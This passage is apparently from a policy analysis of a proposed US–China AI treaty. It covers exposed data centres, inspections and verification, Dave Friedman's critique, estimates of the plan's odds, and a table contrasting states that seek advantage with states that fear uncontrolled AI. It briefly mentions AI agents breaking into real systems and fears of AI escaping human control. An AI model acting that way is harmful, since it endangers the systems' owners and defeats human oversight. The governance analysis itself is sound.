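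The exposed data centres are also the plan's most dangerous feature. During the Cold War, each superpower could detect the other's missile launches, and each knew that the other could too. No instrument gives a comparable warning that an AI project has become dangerous, so the decision to strike might depend on a panel of experts who disagreed. The United States and China might also depend on AI to different degrees. If losing their data centres would cost the United States a tenth of its economy and China a twentieth, a Chinese government that cared mainly about relative power might welcome an excuse to trigger the destruction of both countries' data centres. The United States would face the same temptation if the figures were reversed.

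The writer Dave Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that survive a first attack. By contrast, a data centre near a rival's border is a valuable, vulnerable target, and its owner may feel pressure to use it before losing it. Canada and Mongolia might object to hosting such targets, and Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands might object to rationing the chips and machinery they sell.

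Friedman mainly objects to the terms of Plan A, which gives China access to American methods and time to catch up. Those are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse, but Beijing would see an agreement that preserved a large American lead as containment. He thinks Chinese leaders might understand the danger and still prefer a weaker AI of their own to a stronger one under international supervision. He also doubts that either state could do what the plan requires. An American president would need Congress, the courts and private companies to cooperate, and the Communist Party would have to allow independent audits of projects linked to its military.

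The United States leads in AI by perhaps eight months, but China produces far more batteries, industrial robots and electricity, and may not expect to lose. The author who answered the complaint about disputes partly conceded the point. If China caught up, or did not realise that a few months could be decisive, it would have much less reason to want the deal. The author thought this would make the United States keener, because whichever side is falling behind has more to gain from a treaty. This argument supports the chance of an agreement only if both sides come to want one at the same time.

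Good evidence may also fail to change anyone's mind. The plan's appendix on how the treaty could fail describes regulators who defer to the companies, officials who underestimate risks because they want their projects to succeed, and a leader who races ahead and dares the others to stop him. In these cases the monitoring works, but the people in charge explain the results away. The threat of losing computers is meant to deter deliberate cheating, but it cannot make officials interpret ambiguous results honestly. British officials blamed Huawei's defects on bad engineering, but in a worse political climate they might have called the same defects sabotage.

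The plan could also leave a third country worse off in some respects. The taps would let governments read what passes through the data centres. Computing that kept no record of users' questions would have a worldwide limit equal to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A further 100 million could offer partial protection, and up to 100 billion would offer none. If all three allowances were full, the fully private share would be

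10<sup>5</sup> ÷ (10<sup>5</sup> + 10<sup>8</sup> + 10<sup>11</sup>) ≈ one millionth

The finance ministry would probably not get much of that. It also could not run a new advanced open model on its own server, because the plan bans any more of them. The author replied that the plan would still work fairly well without the ban and with much more private computing.

The United States and China might also adopt the inspections but drop the protections for everyone else. Users in other countries would then depend on two states instead of being controlled by one. The plan's defenders answer that several governments, some of them democracies, would still be less dangerous than one ruler with the only advanced AI. That is probably true, but it would do little to reassure a country that has no say in the arrangement.

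Friedman reports that the authors individually give the plan a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening, and that their analysis puts the chance of such an agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 per cent. Together, these estimates imply about a 2 to 8 per cent chance of reaching the agreement and keeping it sound for a decade. Semafor compares the plan to a fairy tale in which leaders set politics and greed aside. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the aim had been careful analysis, and that he hoped others would turn it into something more persuasive.

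Friedman would start with smaller steps: hotlines, human control over nuclear weapons, shared tests for catastrophic abilities and managed visits to declared civilian data centres. Concessions would be reversible, and a third party would settle disputes. The September channel resembles the hotlines, and the November understanding on military decisions resembles the step on nuclear weapons. The data centre visits would matter more for control, but neither government has announced any.

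### Advantage or fear

These arguments reflect a disagreement about what governments want from AI. Some people think they want an advantage, in which case no host would willingly give up control of a system its rivals depend on. The American investor Marc Andreessen, quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". Trump has said he is reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to preserve American leadership. Friedman says the Chinese Communist Party has a similar outlook and regards technological self-reliance as essential to its security.

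Kokotajlo and his colleagues think that fear can outweigh this ambition. A government that expects a rival's AI to escape human control, or to overwhelm its defences, has a reason to accept inspections in return for inspections of its rival. Amodei's essay also called for global cooperation. Some strategists reach a similar conclusion by reasoning about deterrence. They argue that two states that might sabotage each other's data centres would both benefit from enough openness to prevent a mistaken attack.

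The difference can be stated as two ways of ranking the same outcomes.

| Outcome for a host state | If it mainly wants advantage | If it mainly fears uncontrolled AI and a race |
|---|---|---|
| Only its rival accepts checks | Best | Second |
| Both accept checks | Second | Best |
| Neither accepts checks | Third | Third |
| It alone accepts checks | Worst | Worst |

A state that wants an advantage over its rival does better by refusing checks, whatever the rival does. Even reliable verification will not persuade it to accept them unless refusing or cheating carries a penalty. A state that fears its rival will accept checks once it is confident that the rival has done the same, so better verification could be enough to persuade it. Plan A combines inspections with the threat of destruction because one or both governments may be seeking an advantage.

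Fear of runaway AI is a stronger argument for safety treaties than for proof that no single state controls an AI. A government with that fear has good reason to let inspectors count chips and look for forbidden training. But it may also want its own off switch all the more, and it might consider it reckless to give a foreign ministry a copy that could not be withdrawn. A host state might have a commercial reason to offer the proof, since foreign customers who feared a shutdown could buy elsewhere. This motive would be strongest for a host whose companies were losing business to a rival's open models.

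Transformer's article questions whether the contest is as unavoidable as Andreessen suggests. It argues that technology companies have used the race with China to win military contracts and weaker regulation. If so, what looks like a national interest in keeping control is partly a commercial one, and a government could come to see it differently. But this would not explain why the Chinese government wants self-reliance.

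Recent behaviour fits the argument from advantage fairly well. The United States is ahead and has tightened its controls, while China is behind and asks for cooperation. The agreement on military decisions required little of either side, and nobody can yet check compliance, so either fear or the pursuit of advantage could have produced it. The incident channel is slightly better evidence of fear, because it followed a summer in which AI agents broke into real systems.

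A government would reveal more about its motives by making a concession that put its own interests at risk. For example, the United States could license Chinese inspectors to examine a leading American model in a guarded room, in return for equal access in China. Either government could also use the incident channel to report an accident that the other had not noticed. Timing would also help to distinguish the two explanations. A government that asks for inspections while it is behind but loses interest once it is ahead probably wanted an advantage, whereas one that still accepts them when it is ahead is more likely to be acting out of fear or commercial need.
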